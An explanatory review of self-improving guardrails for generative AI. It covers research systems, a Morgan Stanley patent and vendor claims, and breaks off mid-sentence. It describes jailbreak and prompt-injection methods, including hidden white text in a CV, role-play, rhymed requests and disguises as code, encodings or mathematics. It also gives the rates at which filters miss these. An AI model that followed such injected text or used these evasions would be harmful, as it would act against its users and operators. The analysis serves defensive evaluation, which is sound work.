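# Self-improving security systems for generative AI: the claims, the evidence and the risk of gaming

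## What is a self-improving security system for generative AI?

Generative AI models produce text, code or images in response to requests. Companies offer them to customers, and some people write requests intended to make a model do what its owner forbids. Security systems for generative AI are meant to prevent this. Most are static defences, which stay the same until people update them. A self-improving defence changes its own model, rules or memory using attacks it encounters or generates for practice.

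### Jailbreaks, prompt injection, guardrails and red teaming

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. If they trained it never to swear, a user might get round that by asking for a scene with a foul-mouthed pirate. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in text that the model reads, meant to make it act against its user or operator. A job applicant could add white text on a white page telling any model to rate the CV as excellent, and a recruiter who asks a model for a summary would not see it. This is an indirect prompt injection. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, published a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that covers both the direct and indirect kinds, according to the OECD's summary.

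A guardrail is a separate filter that screens what goes into or comes out of a generative model. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for one with the customer assistant of Transurban, a toll-road operator. Transurban's old assistant offered menus and fixed answers, so no customer could draw an unsafe reply from it. The new one runs on a language model and accepts free text, so a customer can ask it how to pass a toll point without paying. A guardrail can block that request before it reaches the model. Because the filter is separate and usually much smaller than the model it protects, its owner can replace it more often.

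Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. For example, Transurban's staff would be red teaming if they tried to make the assistant promise refunds that do not exist.

### Why a static defence falls behind

New attacks expose two kinds of gap in a fixed filter. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes both in the guardrail that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs for its customers. The filter can miss a familiar harmful request in a new form, such as one rewritten in classical Chinese. It can also miss an ordinarily worded request about a subject missing from its training. A bank might notice, for example, that the filter lets through requests for help with gambling. Sangfor's staff used to close such gaps by hand. They found the attack, sorted and labelled examples, retrained the filter and released it again, which took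 from a few days to a couple of weeks per threat. The team handled three or four threats a month.

How much worse a filter gets in the meantime depends on how the attacks change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of data and did not update it for the next nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The full dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 legitimate requests, dated February to December 2023. The decline was slow, but the data are old and partly simulated, because the researchers estimated the daily use of most of the jailbreaks from votes on a website where people shared them.

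Yang and colleagues found a much steeper fall. They took 100 plainly unsafe requests and disguised each in three ways. Llama Guard, a widely used guardrail from Meta, blocked 72% of the plain versions, 50% of those wrapped in a template, 20% of those embedded in program code and 12% of those in an encoded form. The sample is small, but a drop from 72% to 12% is far too large to be due to sampling chance. Regular retraining may be enough when a filter's performance declines gradually, but if the form of the requests changes suddenly, a person or a monitoring system first has to notice that the filter is failing.

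### The learning loop, step by step

A self-improving defence repeats a cycle called the learning loop. For example, a bank might have a chatbot that answers questions about cards and accounts and has been trained to refuse investment tips. Customers might then discover that it will name shares to buy if they ask in rhyme.

The loop starts by finding a failure, so the system first narrows Monday's conversations to a few suspicious ones. Software can pick out requests that lie far from anything in the filter's training data, as the rhymes do. Ming and colleagues use such a distance measure to look for unfamiliar subjects, and pass a group of conversations to a person only when it has at least 30 members. The bank can also screen the answers, since a list of shares to buy is easy to recognise however odd the question was. In *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), the system saves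 a request for learning when its output filter catches something that the input filter missed. Failures can also be found with generated attacks, without waiting for customers. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a guardrail that trains continuously on attacks from a second program, which keeps developing new ones.

Next, a judge reviews each suspicious conversation and returns a verdict with a reason. A rhymed birthday greeting is unusual but harmless, whereas a rhymed question that yields share tips is a real failure. The judge is usually a model or a panel of models. Slater (2025) built a system, described in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, whose judge returns a yes or no, a category of failure and its reasoning. A mistake in judging affects the later steps because the defence then learns from a wrong label.

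The third step turns the confirmed failure into a candidate update. For the bank, this might be a few thousand invented rhyming requests, half for share tips and half for something allowed, such as opening hours. Without the allowed requests, the filter could learn to block all rhymes. Ming and colleagues generate about 4,000 examples per round, half harmful and half legitimate.

The bank then tests the updated filter on three sets of requests: rhymes not used in training, older attacks that the previous version stopped, and everyday customer questions. This test is a release gate, which is a test or human approval that an update must pass before it takes effect. Sangfor's release gate requires a score of at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and a loss of no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

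The last step is to release the approved update, which puts a new filter into use with customers. Tuesday's conversations then become the input for the next round's first step. The bank would be wise to keep Monday's version so it can restore it if complaints rise.

Real systems often shorten this sequence. Slater's system writes a rule and applies it after little more than a format check. Piet and colleagues let their detector label each week's requests and then retrain it on those labels, which combines the finding and judging steps.

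### What changes, and who approves it

In the systems described here, engineers design a loop that changes one or more of five things. The loop does not redesign itself, although the word "self-improving" can suggest that. The table shows what each kind of update would mean for the bank. "Weights" are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers.

| What changes | The bank's update | Main drawback |
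|---|---|---|
| Protected model's weights | Retrain the chatbot to refuse rhymed requests for tips | Retraining a large model is expensive |
| Guardrail's weights | Retrain the filter on rhymed examples | It needs good training data and computing time |
| Learned rules | Add a word pattern or similarity test that blocks such requests | An attack in a new form may match no rule |
| Stored examples | Save the rhymed request and compare later ones with it | The attack must become known before the system can store it |
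| Prompts | Add a sentence about rhyme to the instructions that the filter's model reads | A new form may fall outside the instructions |

Ming and colleagues, Piet and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues retrain the guardrail. Slater's system writes rules, and Chang and colleagues' system stores examples. The drawbacks listed for rules, prompts and stored examples come from Ming and colleagues, whose own method competes with these approaches, but Chang and colleagues' own results partly support them. A few stored examples brought detection close to 100% for attacks built on a fixed template. Detection stayed much weaker against attacks that another model rewrites at each attempt, because the rewritten versions resemble one another less.

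The amount of human work varies independently of which part of the system changes. People handled every step of Sangfor's old routine. Now they confirm that a failure is real, which takes about two hours per threat, and take over any case that the loop fails to close. Ming and colleagues keep the confirmation step partly to protect against poisoning, in which an attacker feeds the loop experiences that teach it something harmful to its owner. Piet and colleagues need human labels only for the first month. Slater's rules take effect without approval, although an operator can switch any of them off later. Chang and colleagues' system updates its store without human involvement.

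### How to measure a defence

Every screened request falls into one of four groups. The filter can block an attack (a true positive) or miss it (a false negative), and it can block a legitimate request (a false positive) or let it through (a true negative). Researchers combine these counts as follows:

- Attack success rate = attacks that achieve their aim ÷ all attacks attempted
- True positive rate = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)
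- False positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)
- F1 = 100 × 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The true positive rate is also called recall, detection rate or defence success rate. An attack that the input filter misses can still fail, because the protected model may refuse it or a second filter may catch the answer. A system with a mediocre input filter can therefore have few successful attacks, so the true positive rate is not simply 100% minus the attack success rate.

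A true positive rate means little without a false positive rate, because a filter that blocks everything catches every attack. *DARWIN*'s guardrail recognises on average 95.0% of the unsafe material in nine test collections, but that figure doesn't measure how many legitimate requests it blocks. When attacks are rare, even a modest false positive rate can mean that most blocked requests are legitimate. If a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are attacks, a filter that catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 4% of the rest stops 950 attacks and 39,960 legitimate requests, so only about one in 43 blocked requests is an attack.

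F1 also depends on the share of attacks among the requests. If testers give this filter 1,000 attacks and 1,000 legitimate requests, it wrongly blocks 40 legitimate requests and scores 95.5. On the million requests above, the same filter scores 4.5. Most published tests contain a far larger share of attacks than a bank's chatbot would receive, so a high F1 score doesn't show how many customers the filter would wrongly block. The formula also varies between papers. Chang and colleagues average the F1 scores of the attack and legitimate classes, weighted by their size, while Ming and colleagues score only the harmful class.

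This is why Piet and colleagues report detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In the example, that rate would block 999 legitimate requests instead of 39,960.

The choice of legitimate requests can affect the measured false positive rate more than the choice of filter. Chang and colleagues measured a rate of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 on harmless requests that they had mostly generated with a language model. Slater measured 43.08% for the same guardrail, which flagged 224 of 520 legitimate requests from a public collection. Some of Slater's requests touch on sex, hate speech or violence, which probably explains part of the difference. The bank could not use either figure to predict how often the guardrail would flag its own customers' legitimate requests.

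### How to tell whether learning helped

A low attack success rate does not show that a defence improved itself, because it may have been good from the start. Evaluators can isolate the effect of learning by running the same system twice from the same starting point, once with the learning loop on and once with it off, then testing both versions on attacks that neither has seen, at the same false positive rate.

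Piet and colleagues' detector comes closest to this. With weekly retraining on its own labels, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A version frozen after the first month caught 95.8%. But the gain depended on good initial training. When the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month, and was allowed 1% false positives, the retrained version caught 97.5% and the frozen one 98.0%.

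Slater's results show how easy it is to omit a comparison with the same system without learning. His system let through only 0.27% of attacks, but he concedes that the rate would stay low with the learning parts switched off, because the judge screens every answer before the user sees it. A better test froze the learned rules and tried them on 260 new attacks. They blocked 68.5% at the input, where a system without learning would have had no rules. The loop therefore moved much of the work from a slow, expensive judge to a fast filter, but did little to reduce the share of attacks that reached users.

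Chang and colleagues report that input detection rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts. They began with an empty store, which exaggerates the loop's benefit, because anyone releasing a static defence would first fill its store with known attacks.

"Attacks it has not seen" can also mean several things. Yang and colleagues compared guardrails with and without learning on 50 held-out prompts per attack type. Those that learned improved quickly, but they had just trained on other prompts of the same type. Learning about one type of attack helps less against another. Ming and colleagues' guardrail began with an F1 of 57.95 on requests disguised as mathematics. Five rounds of learning about other threats raised that to 68.67, and a round on the mathematical disguise itself raised it to 97.00. Piet and colleagues tested their self-trained detector on two entirely unfamiliar kinds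 of machine-generated attack. Of the attacks that drew harmful answers from the model, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. None of these attacks came from an adaptive attacker, who knows or probes the defence and changes the attack accordingly.

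## What do the patent holders and vendors claim?

Companies that patent or sell self-improving defences describe much the same learning loop as researchers do, but they publish far less about how well it works. The most detailed description is in US patent 12,632,569, which Morgan Stanley Services Group applied for on 16 July 2025 and received on 19 May 2026. *Systems and methods for continuous self-improving artificial intelligence security* (Zhou, Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that attacks a generative model, checks the results and retrains the model on the attacks that worked.

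### The loop in Morgan Stanley's patent

The tests come from a library of known attacks, a language model that writes new ones, and outside feeds. The library combines public collections with attacks the owner generates using tools such as promptfoo. It covers jailbreaks, attempts to extract data, prompts that confuse the roles of user and assistant, and requests disguised by encoding. The feeds come from security companies and sites such as GitHub, where people share collections of attacks.

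The system sends each test to the protected model, which the patent calls the target, and records the result in a vulnerability report. Each entry holds the attack and its goal, the target's answer, a score of 1 if the attack succeeded or 0 if it failed, the reasoning for that score, the answer the target should have given, and the target's version. If the bank from the earlier example ran this loop, one entry might include a rhymed request for share tips, the chatbot's list of shares, a score of 1, and a note that the chatbot should have refused.

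The marks in the report can be wrong, so a validation step checks them. The next step depends on both the mark and the check:

| Mark in the report | Validation finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Breach | Retrain the target on prompts based on this attack |
| Breach | No breach | Write new tests based on this one |
| No breach | Breach | Write new tests based on this one |
| No breach | No breach | No further step |

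A breach that the report missed therefore leads to more tests of the same sort rather than straight to retraining. These give the system another chance to record the breach correctly in the next round. This is sensible because a test that was marked wrongly probably resembles others that would be marked wrongly too.

Sangfor's loop includes a release gate and adds legitimate requests to the training set. Zhou and colleagues describe neither safeguard. Without them, retraining could cause the model to refuse legitimate requests, a problem known as over-refusal. One of the public feeds they list has "benign" in its name, but they describe no check that the retrained model still answers ordinary customers.

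### How the panel scores an attack

The patent contains two methods of validation, which an owner can use separately or together. In the weighted panel, several language models read the report and each returns a confidence score, Pᵢ. Each model also has a weight, Wᵢ, and the panel's score is the weighted sum:

s = Σ WᵢPᵢ = W₁P₁ + W₂P₂ + … + WₙPₙ

A score above 0.70 indicates a successful attack and a score below 0.30 an unsuccessful one. Anything in between is inconclusive. Users can change these cut-offs.

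The weights come from two benchmarks for detecting prompt injection. One is the Prompt Injection Test (PINT), which the security company Lakera runs. The other is the Prompt Injection Detection Bench (PIDB), which uses public datasets and gives an F1 score on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's weight is its average on the two benchmarks divided by the sum of all the models' averages. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with three invented models:

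| Model | PINT | PIDB | Average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 33.3% |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 38.9% |
| Model 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 27.8% |

Suppose this panel reviews the rhymed request. If Models 1 and 2 each return 0.9 and Model 3 returns 0.2, the score is 0.333 × 0.9 + 0.389 × 0.9 + 0.278 × 0.2 = 0.71, a successful attack. If Model 2 returns the 0.2 and the other two return 0.9, the score falls to 0.63, which is inconclusive. The score is lower in the second case because Model 2 has the best benchmark results and therefore the most weight.

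The patent's worked example doesn't follow this rule. Two models, each with a weight of 0.5, return confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85, a successful attack. Zhou and colleagues divide this by two and get 0.425, which is inconclusive. The weights already add up to 1, so the extra division caps every score at 0.5, below the 0.70 threshold for a successful attack. If the two stands for the number of models, the highest possible score falls to 0.33 with three models and 0.25 with four. With four models, the system would classify every attack as unsuccessful and never retrain the target.

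This is probably a drafting error, and the formula doesn't appear in the claims, the numbered paragraphs that define what a patent protects. But anyone who had run the panel as the example describes would soon have noticed that it never confirmed an attack, so the example gives no reason to think that the inventors had tested the method.

The claims also handle doubtful cases differently from the description. They set a single threshold and count any result that scores below it as inaccurate, so an inconclusive case would lead to new tests, just as a wrong one does. In the description, a low score means that the attack failed, but in the claims it means that the report was wrong. If an engineer used the description's score with the claims' threshold, the system would treat a correctly recorded failed attack as an error.

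### What the benchmarks measure

The benchmarks also measure a different skill from the one the panel needs, which is a more serious problem than the arithmetic. PINT tests whether a detector can recognise an injection in an input, but the panel has to decide whether an attack succeeded, which also requires understanding the target's answer. A model might recognise the trick in a rhymed request but misjudge whether a vague reply about "promising companies" amounts to a share tip.

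A detector can also score high on PINT while producing many false positives. The only real measurements in the patent are PINT results for a detector made by another company, Protect AI, which scored 91.57% overall. Lakera (2024) lists the same score for that detector, dated more than a year before Morgan Stanley's application. The score is the unweighted average of the detector's accuracy in six categories, so 15 injections from public datasets count as much as 1,092 ordinary chats. Across the three harmless categories, the detector wrongly flags 319 of 2,845 inputs, a false positive rate of 11.2%. For public documents alone, the rate is 21.9%.

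PIDB's reliance on public datasets is another concern. Lakera argues in *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* that developers have tuned their detectors so closely to public benchmarks that buyers can no longer learn much from the scores. Lakera has an interest in this argument, because it promotes its own benchmark and sells the detector that ranks first on it. Still, a panel that weights its models by their scores on public tests could give the most influence to one that had already been trained on the test data.

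### The expert agents

In the other validation method, three specialised models examine each attack and a fourth decides whether to confirm it. The AI expert, trained on research papers, looks for weaknesses in the target's design that the attack exploited. The security expert compares the attack with catalogues of known techniques. The ethics expert checks whether the target gave an answer that a highly ethical person would have withheld. The decision agent reads their verdicts and reasons, and confirms an attack if at least two experts report a success or a violation, or if one has very strong evidence.

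The written reasons give an engineer more to inspect than a single number does. However, the instructions for the decision agent mix up two questions. The AI and security experts report whether the attack succeeded, while the decision agent's final answer records whether the prompt was an attack. If the chatbot refuses a rhymed request for share tips, the request is still an attack, but there has been no breach and there is no reason to retrain.

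The decision rules can also conflict. If one expert agent has strong evidence of a breach and the other two see nothing wrong, one rule confirms the attack and another rejects it by majority. The decision agent must then judge whose evidence is clearer. Zhou and colleagues expect a panel to be more accurate than any single model, but this depends on its members making different mistakes. The patent also allows the expert agents to train on one another's output, which could make their mistakes more alike.

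### What the patent asserts and what the grant establishes

Zhou and colleagues list several possible advantages of their loop: automatic and continuous updating, less reliance on human experts for red teaming and repairs, use with many kinds of AI system, and lower cost. They measure none of these, and report no attack success rates before and after retraining, no false positive rate, no comparison with a static defence and no costs. The claim of lower cost especially needs evidence, because the loop retrains the protected model and uses several other models to check the tests.

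A US patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling the claimed invention. Before granting one, an examiner compares the claims with earlier work and decides whether the invention is new, not obvious and sufficiently described. The examiner does not build the system or measure its performance, and the applicant does not need a working version. A court can later declare the patent invalid.

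The grant means that the patent office accepted this combination of steps as new and not obvious. The published list of references contains 16 earlier US patent documents and no research papers. The grant is not evidence that the loop reduces successful attacks, or that Morgan Stanley uses it.

The patent also does not give Morgan Stanley a monopoly on self-improving defences. Both of the main claims require a weighted panel and retraining the target. Infringement generally requires every element of a claim, so a company that updates only a separate guardrail would probably not infringe either one.

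### Promptfoo and Enkrypt AI

Promptfoo sells the testing tool that the patent mentions and a guardrail that learns from red teaming. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying the company. Promptfoo's sales page, *AI Guardrails that learn & adapt*, advertises a system that "continuously learns" and becomes stronger "with every attempted breach".

Promptfoo's documentation, *Adaptive Guardrails*, describes a more modest process. A customer runs a red-team scan, and the software turns the successful attacks into written policies, a kind of learned rule. The customer can test these policies before saving them. Later scans change the guardrail only if the customer regenerates it by hand, and a real attack does not start an update. The scans also produce no policies for tool calls, the actions a model takes through other programs, so customers must add those themselves.

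Promptfoo also acknowledges that the guardrail blocks patterns similar to those already found, and that entirely new types of attack require more red teaming. Each prompt asking a model to write a policy contains only five example attacks, and the software checks a policy against at most 50 examples. Promptfoo doesn't state whether these 50 include the attacks used to write the policy, or any legitimate requests. If they are all familiar attacks, passing the check is little evidence that a policy will block new attacks, and no evidence that it will let legitimate requests through.

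An older version of the documentation, also titled *Adaptive Guardrails*, lists automatic updating as a feature, but users have to click a button to update the guardrail after new tests. It describes false positives as "minimal" and gives no number. Manual updating is not continuous learning, but it lets customers test each policy before saving it and keep bad ones out of use.

Enkrypt AI, another security vendor, describes a similar cycle in *Enhancing AI Guardrails with Red Teaming* (2025). Its red team finds attacks that get through, its engineers add them to the guardrail's training data, and the red team attacks the new version. The company's programming interface automates part of this work. It takes a summary of red-team results and returns guardrail settings meant to block the behaviour the tests revealed, according to Enkrypt AI's *Generate a guardrail and policy for risk mitigation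 based on summary*.

Testing the new version improves on the patent's description, which includes no check before an update takes effect. But Enkrypt AI gives no pass mark for the second test and no detection rate or false positive rate before or after an update. It advertises tests in more than 300 risk categories, which shows how widely it looks for failures but not how many of them the updated guardrail stops. To support its claim that its guardrails anticipate new threats, the company would need to test them on attacks that were absent from the training data, and it presents no such test.

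### Silmaril's numbers

Silmaril, a start-up founded in 2026, sells a filter for AI agents, which are models that can act through other software. Its own attack programs search a customer's application for weaknesses, and the filter then retrains on what they find. YesPress' *Silmaril Wants to Be the Firewall Standing Between Your AI Agent* (2026) reports the company's figures as 95.6% accuracy across 131 attack techniques, decisions in about 20 milliseconds and retraining in under 60 minutes. YesPress adds that these figures come from Silmaril and its investor's launch materials, and that no independent benchmarks were available. No published test set or outside test has been found.

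The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the test set. Accuracy is the share of all inputs that a filter classifies correctly, so it depends on how many of them are attacks. In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks among 1,000,000 requests, a filter that never blocked anything would be 99.9% accurate. If every input in Silmaril's test was an attack, 95.6% would be a detection rate, and the test would not have measured false positives. The number of attempts and the number of legitimate requests can't be worked out from the number of techniques.

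The retraining time is also limited as a measure, because it shows only how quickly an update is ready. The update could still miss a slightly different form of the attack or block more legitimate work. For comparison, Sangfor's engineers publish the scores that an update must reach on both new and old threats.

Y Combinator's *Silmaril*, a listing by the start-up's investor, makes the bolder claims that the product blocks twice as many threats as the best current defences and has prevented $28 million in damage. If 95.6% were a detection rate from the same test, the best competitor would have caught at most 47.8% of threats. Yet four detectors from other companies score above 90% in Lakera's table of PINT scores. Those scores are not detection rates, but the gap suggests that the comparison depends heavily on the choice of test or measure. The damage figure depends on an estimate of what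 each blocked attack would have cost if it had succeeded, and the listing does not explain how the estimate was made.

### Claims to be first, and more useful disclosures

One of Silmaril's founders calls it the world's first self-healing defence against prompt injection. SPLX, another vendor, says its platform was the first to turn red-team results automatically into ready-to-use guardrails. Enkrypt AI published its own version of the cycle in February 2025, before Silmaril existed. The products differ in detail, so each company may mean "first" in a narrow sense, but the general idea is common. Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, offers a related service that recommends guardrail settings after a red-team scan (*Remediation Recommendations for AI Red Teaming Risk Assessment*).

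The vendors are right that defences need updating. NIST describes a proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adaptive adversarial prompt, and advises developers to keep looking for attacks that break their systems. The proof supports regular updating, but it doesn't show that any particular product does it well. A self-improving defence is also fixed between updates, so the same limit presumably applies to it then.

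Some developers disclose details that a buyer can use, even disappointing ones. StackOne, a software company, says that each week its system searches public sites for new attack techniques, tries them on several leading models and on its current filter, proposes training examples for the gaps it confirms, and retrains the filter. The system then submits a pull request, a proposed code change that engineers can inspect before they accept it. Product Hunt's *AEGIS*, a launch notice for an open-source defence, reports that the developers tested their detectors with attacks that evolved from earlier successful ones, and that hardening the detectors "barely moves the number" against an adaptive attacker.

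## How does a guardrail retrain itself on attacks it missed?

Sangfor has published much more about its learning loop than the vendors have about theirs, including the formulas, the thresholds and the scores from six rounds of updates. The system, which Ming and colleagues call Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), retrains a small filter with 1.7 billion weights that labels each conversation harmful or legitimate and gives a short reason. Sangfor trained the first version on about 200,000 examples in Chinese and English and put it into production on 30 March 2026.

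### How SESG finds missed attacks

A new jailbreak technique or a harmful subject that the filter wasn't trained on can start a round of retraining. Sangfor's staff look for new techniques themselves because they consider automatic detection too unreliable. They draw on customer reports, their own red teaming, research papers and security forums. They then describe the technique and collect at least 30 examples of it.

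Customers report most of the missing subjects, but SESG also searches for them with a novelty score. A separate model turns each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The score is the average distance between a new conversation and its ten nearest neighbours in the training data:

s(x) = (1/k) Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))], with k = 10

Here x is the new conversation, x′ is each neighbour in turn, φ gives the embedding, and cos measures how similar two embeddings are, with 1 for the same direction. If a question about card fees has a similarity of 0.9 to each of its ten neighbours, its score is 0.1. A question about betting systems whose neighbours all have a similarity of 0.6 or less would score at least 0.4.

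SESG scores every training example against the rest and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. So even if customers' conversations matched the training data exactly, SESG would flag about 10,000 in every million. It groups the flagged conversations by meaning, and staff see only the larger groups. Once the filter has learned a subject, the new examples join the training data and SESG stops flagging that subject.

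Ming and colleagues do not report how many harmful subjects the score found, how many it missed or how many groups were false alarms. The score probably works best when a subject is far from everything in the training data. One of the six threats Sangfor published is false claims about territory, such as a question about hot pot that wrongly places the Chinese city of Chongqing in South Korea. That question may lie close to ordinary questions about food, so the score could miss it.

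Piet and colleagues tested a way to find new jailbreaks that doesn't depend on how unusual the request looks. Their monitor starts with conversations in which the model gave a harmful answer. It separates the disguise from the harmful request, combines the disguise with ten other harmful requests, and reports a jailbreak if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm. Their self-trained detector mostly missed two kinds of machine-generated attack. Among the attacks that drew harmful answers, the monitor caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other. They consider its 1% false positive rate too high for automatic retraining, but the monitor could alert staff. It would not detect openly worded requests about a new harmful subject, such as gambling, because they contain no disguise to reuse.

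### From 30 examples to a training set

Language models then write about 4,000 training examples for the round. For a new jailbreak technique, a model works out the rewriting rules from the 30 examples and applies them to plain requests from a store of more than 100,000, in which the harmful requests cover ten categories. If the technique were rhyme, the batch would include rhymed requests for weapons and forged documents as well as share tips, so the filter could learn to recognise harmful rhymed requests on any subject. Most of the legitimate half of the batch would be harmless requests in rhyme.

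For a new subject, the models imitate the 30 examples and vary the details. The legitimate half consists entirely of requests that closely resemble harmful ones. If the harmful examples ask how to win at baccarat, the legitimate ones might ask how to help a relative stop gambling. If the legitimate ones asked about opening hours instead, the filter could score well by blocking every mention of gambling.

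In a second stage, a judge checks each label in the batch using instructions specific to the threat, because a general question such as "is this harmful?" tends to produce the same answer for a betting guide and a warning against betting. For a new technique, SESG also checks that the examples cover all ten categories and that 20–30% of the legitimate ones are near misses. Faulty examples go back for rewriting. Both the examples and the judge's instructions depend on the description staff wrote at the start, so this stage would probably not catch a mistake in that description.

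### Concentrating on the filter's own mistakes

SESG next removes many of the easy examples, which the deployed filter already handles well. The filter classifies each example eight times. An example counts as hard if the filter misclassifies it at least once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. All other examples count as easy.

SESG keeps every hard example and adds some easy ones. It adds one easy example for every four hard ones in the class the filter handles worse (harmful or legitimate), and one for every two in the class it handles better. This keeps the training set from containing too many examples of the weaker class, and continues training the filter on what it already does well.

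On role-play requests, for example, Sangfor's first filter caught 97.4% of the harmful ones but wrongly blocked 66.9% of the legitimate ones, so it most needed retraining on legitimate examples. The published totals imply that the batch contained about 1,104 hard legitimate examples and 570 hard harmful ones. SESG added about 276 easy legitimate examples and 285 easy harmful ones, bringing the total to 2,235.

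Ming and colleagues compared this method with three alternatives on two threats:

| Training examples kept | F1 on gambling (examples) | F1 on role-play (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.32 (4,000) | 98.46 (4,000) |
| Hard only | 90.06 (2,080) | 89.37 (1,674) |
| Hard plus easy, in SESG's proportions | 98.61 (2,740) | 98.44 (2,235) |
| Hard plus easy, proportions reversed | 94.00 (2,980) | 97.26 (2,368) |

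SESG's method did about as well as the full batch with 31% and 44% fewer examples, so its main benefit is a smaller training set. Training on only the hard examples gave the worst results. The role-play score of 89.37 in that row is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the published detection rate. The published detection and false positive rates give an F1 of 93.6, so leaving out the easy examples lowered the role-play score by about 5 points instead of 9. Reversing the proportions lowered the score by 4.6 points on gambling and 1.2 on role-play. With one published result per setting, the smaller difference could be chance variation between training runs.

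### Retraining and the release gate

SESG then trains a new filter on the examples kept from all rounds so far, starting from the base model, the general-purpose language model on which every version is built. Ming and colleagues write in their overview that training starts from the deployed filter, but they give the base model as the starting point in both their detailed description and their training settings. Starting from the base model each time lets Sangfor discard a bad update without leaving traces of it in later versions.

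If the new filter's F1 score on the new threat is below 90, SESG generates new training examples. If the filter meets the release gate's 95-point minimum and 5-point limit on F1 losses, it can go into use. In all other cases, SESG tries to repair the filter with reinforcement learning. The filter classifies each example eight times and is rewarded for correct labels and penalized more for a missed attack than for a false positive. A threat that fails twice goes to Sangfor's staff.

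Two of the six published rounds needed this repair. It raised F1 from 92.65 to 96.65 on requests in classical Chinese and from 93.46 to 98.44 on role-play. The role-play repair also raised the scores on all four earlier threats, but it lowered the score from 73.19 to 68.67 on requests disguised as mathematics, which the filter had not yet been trained on. The release gate cannot detect such a loss because it tests only threats that Sangfor already knows.

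### Results of the six rounds

The next table shows F1 on each threat. The static column gives the best score among eight guardrails from other developers, which have between 0.6 and 9 billion weights each.

| Threat, in order of learning | First filter | After its own round | After all six rounds | Best static guardrail | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 | 93.39 | 93.59 |
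| False claims about territory | 21.56 | 98.98 | 99.12 | 27.05 | 18.80 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 60.96 | 99.21 | 99.22 | 88.79 | 70.05 |
| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 98.61 | 98.20 | 84.24 | 86.35 |
| Harmful role-play | 84.13 | 98.44 | 97.87 | 86.59 | 94.49 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 57.95 | 97.00 | 97.00 | 78.35 | 92.52 |

The gains are far too large to be noise. On the test set for false claims about territory, which has 3,829 cases, F1 rose from 21.56 to 98.98. But the comparison with static guardrails partly measures differences in their rules. Sangfor's categories follow the content regulations of the country where it operates, and a guardrail built elsewhere may have no reason to block a question that puts Chongqing in South Korea. Llama Guard 3's score of 0.88 on this set shows how far its rules differ from Sangfor's, but is little evidence of how well it could learn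 them.

Sangfor's team built both the system and these six test sets, which come mostly from customers' conversations. Ming and colleagues kept the 30 starting examples out of the tests, which prevents the most obvious form of leakage. But they appear to have used the same test scores to decide which filters to release, so every published filter had to score at least 95 on its own threat. SESG allows few attempts per threat, so this probably inflates the scores only slightly.

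The paper is less clear about how the team chose the test cases. In an appendix, Ming and colleagues write that the harmful cases are ones the guardrail let through. But the first filter caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play cases, and the version used just before the role-play round must have caught at least 77% of them to reach its F1 of 87.33. The legitimate cases include requests that the guardrail had wrongly blocked, so they are probably harder than everyday ones. The filter's false positive rate of 1.5% on the gambling set therefore doesn't predict how many of a bank's customers it would block.

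Three other test sets are a more independent check. Ming and colleagues took one from published data and reproduced the other two from published attack methods. These sets contain no legitimate requests, so their F1 scores depend only on detection and can be converted into detection rates. Over the six rounds, detection rose from 60% to 89% on the classical Chinese attack, from 70% to 94% on the role-play attack and from 56% to 86% on an attack that uses formal logic. So the filter learned something beyond its own customers' wording. But it missed 14% of the logic attacks, even though it scored 97.00 on Sangfor's own mathematical test. AdaptiveGuard did better on the published role-play attack, with about 98%.

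General screening barely changed between the first filter and the last. F1 rose by 0.1 to 3.0 points on five public benchmarks and fell by 0.2 on a sixth. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, the final filter scored 82.68, below all three sizes of Qwen3Guard, a static guardrail. The team also repeated the six rounds with three other base models of 2 to 8 billion weights. All three reached at least 95 on each of the six threats, so the method does not depend on one model.

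The main paper and its seven appendices contain no test against an adaptive attacker. The three published attacks are fixed lists of prompts, which nobody changed in response to what the filter blocked. The results show that SESG can close a gap once Sangfor knows about it, but not how much effort an attacker would need to find the next one.

### The production record

From April to June 2026, Sangfor needed its guardrail to cover 15 more threats, and SESG added coverage for 14. SESG failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generate its examples write that language poorly.

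This is rare evidence that a learning loop works outside a laboratory, though staff had to confirm each threat first. "Closed" means that the updated filter passed Sangfor's own tests. Ming and colleagues do not report whether fewer attacks reached customers' models afterwards, or whether customers complained that more requests were wrongly blocked. They chose the six threats in the table as representative and publish no scores for the other eight threats that SESG closed. They have released the nine test sets, so outsiders can use them to test other guardrails, but they have not announced a release of the filter.

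### Why AdaptiveGuard misses harmful requests that look ordinary

AdaptiveGuard, the system that Yang and colleagues built with Transurban, tries to do without people in the finding step. It is a much smaller filter, with 137 million weights, and it updates itself whenever a request looks unfamiliar. The measure of unfamiliarity is the Mahalanobis distance:

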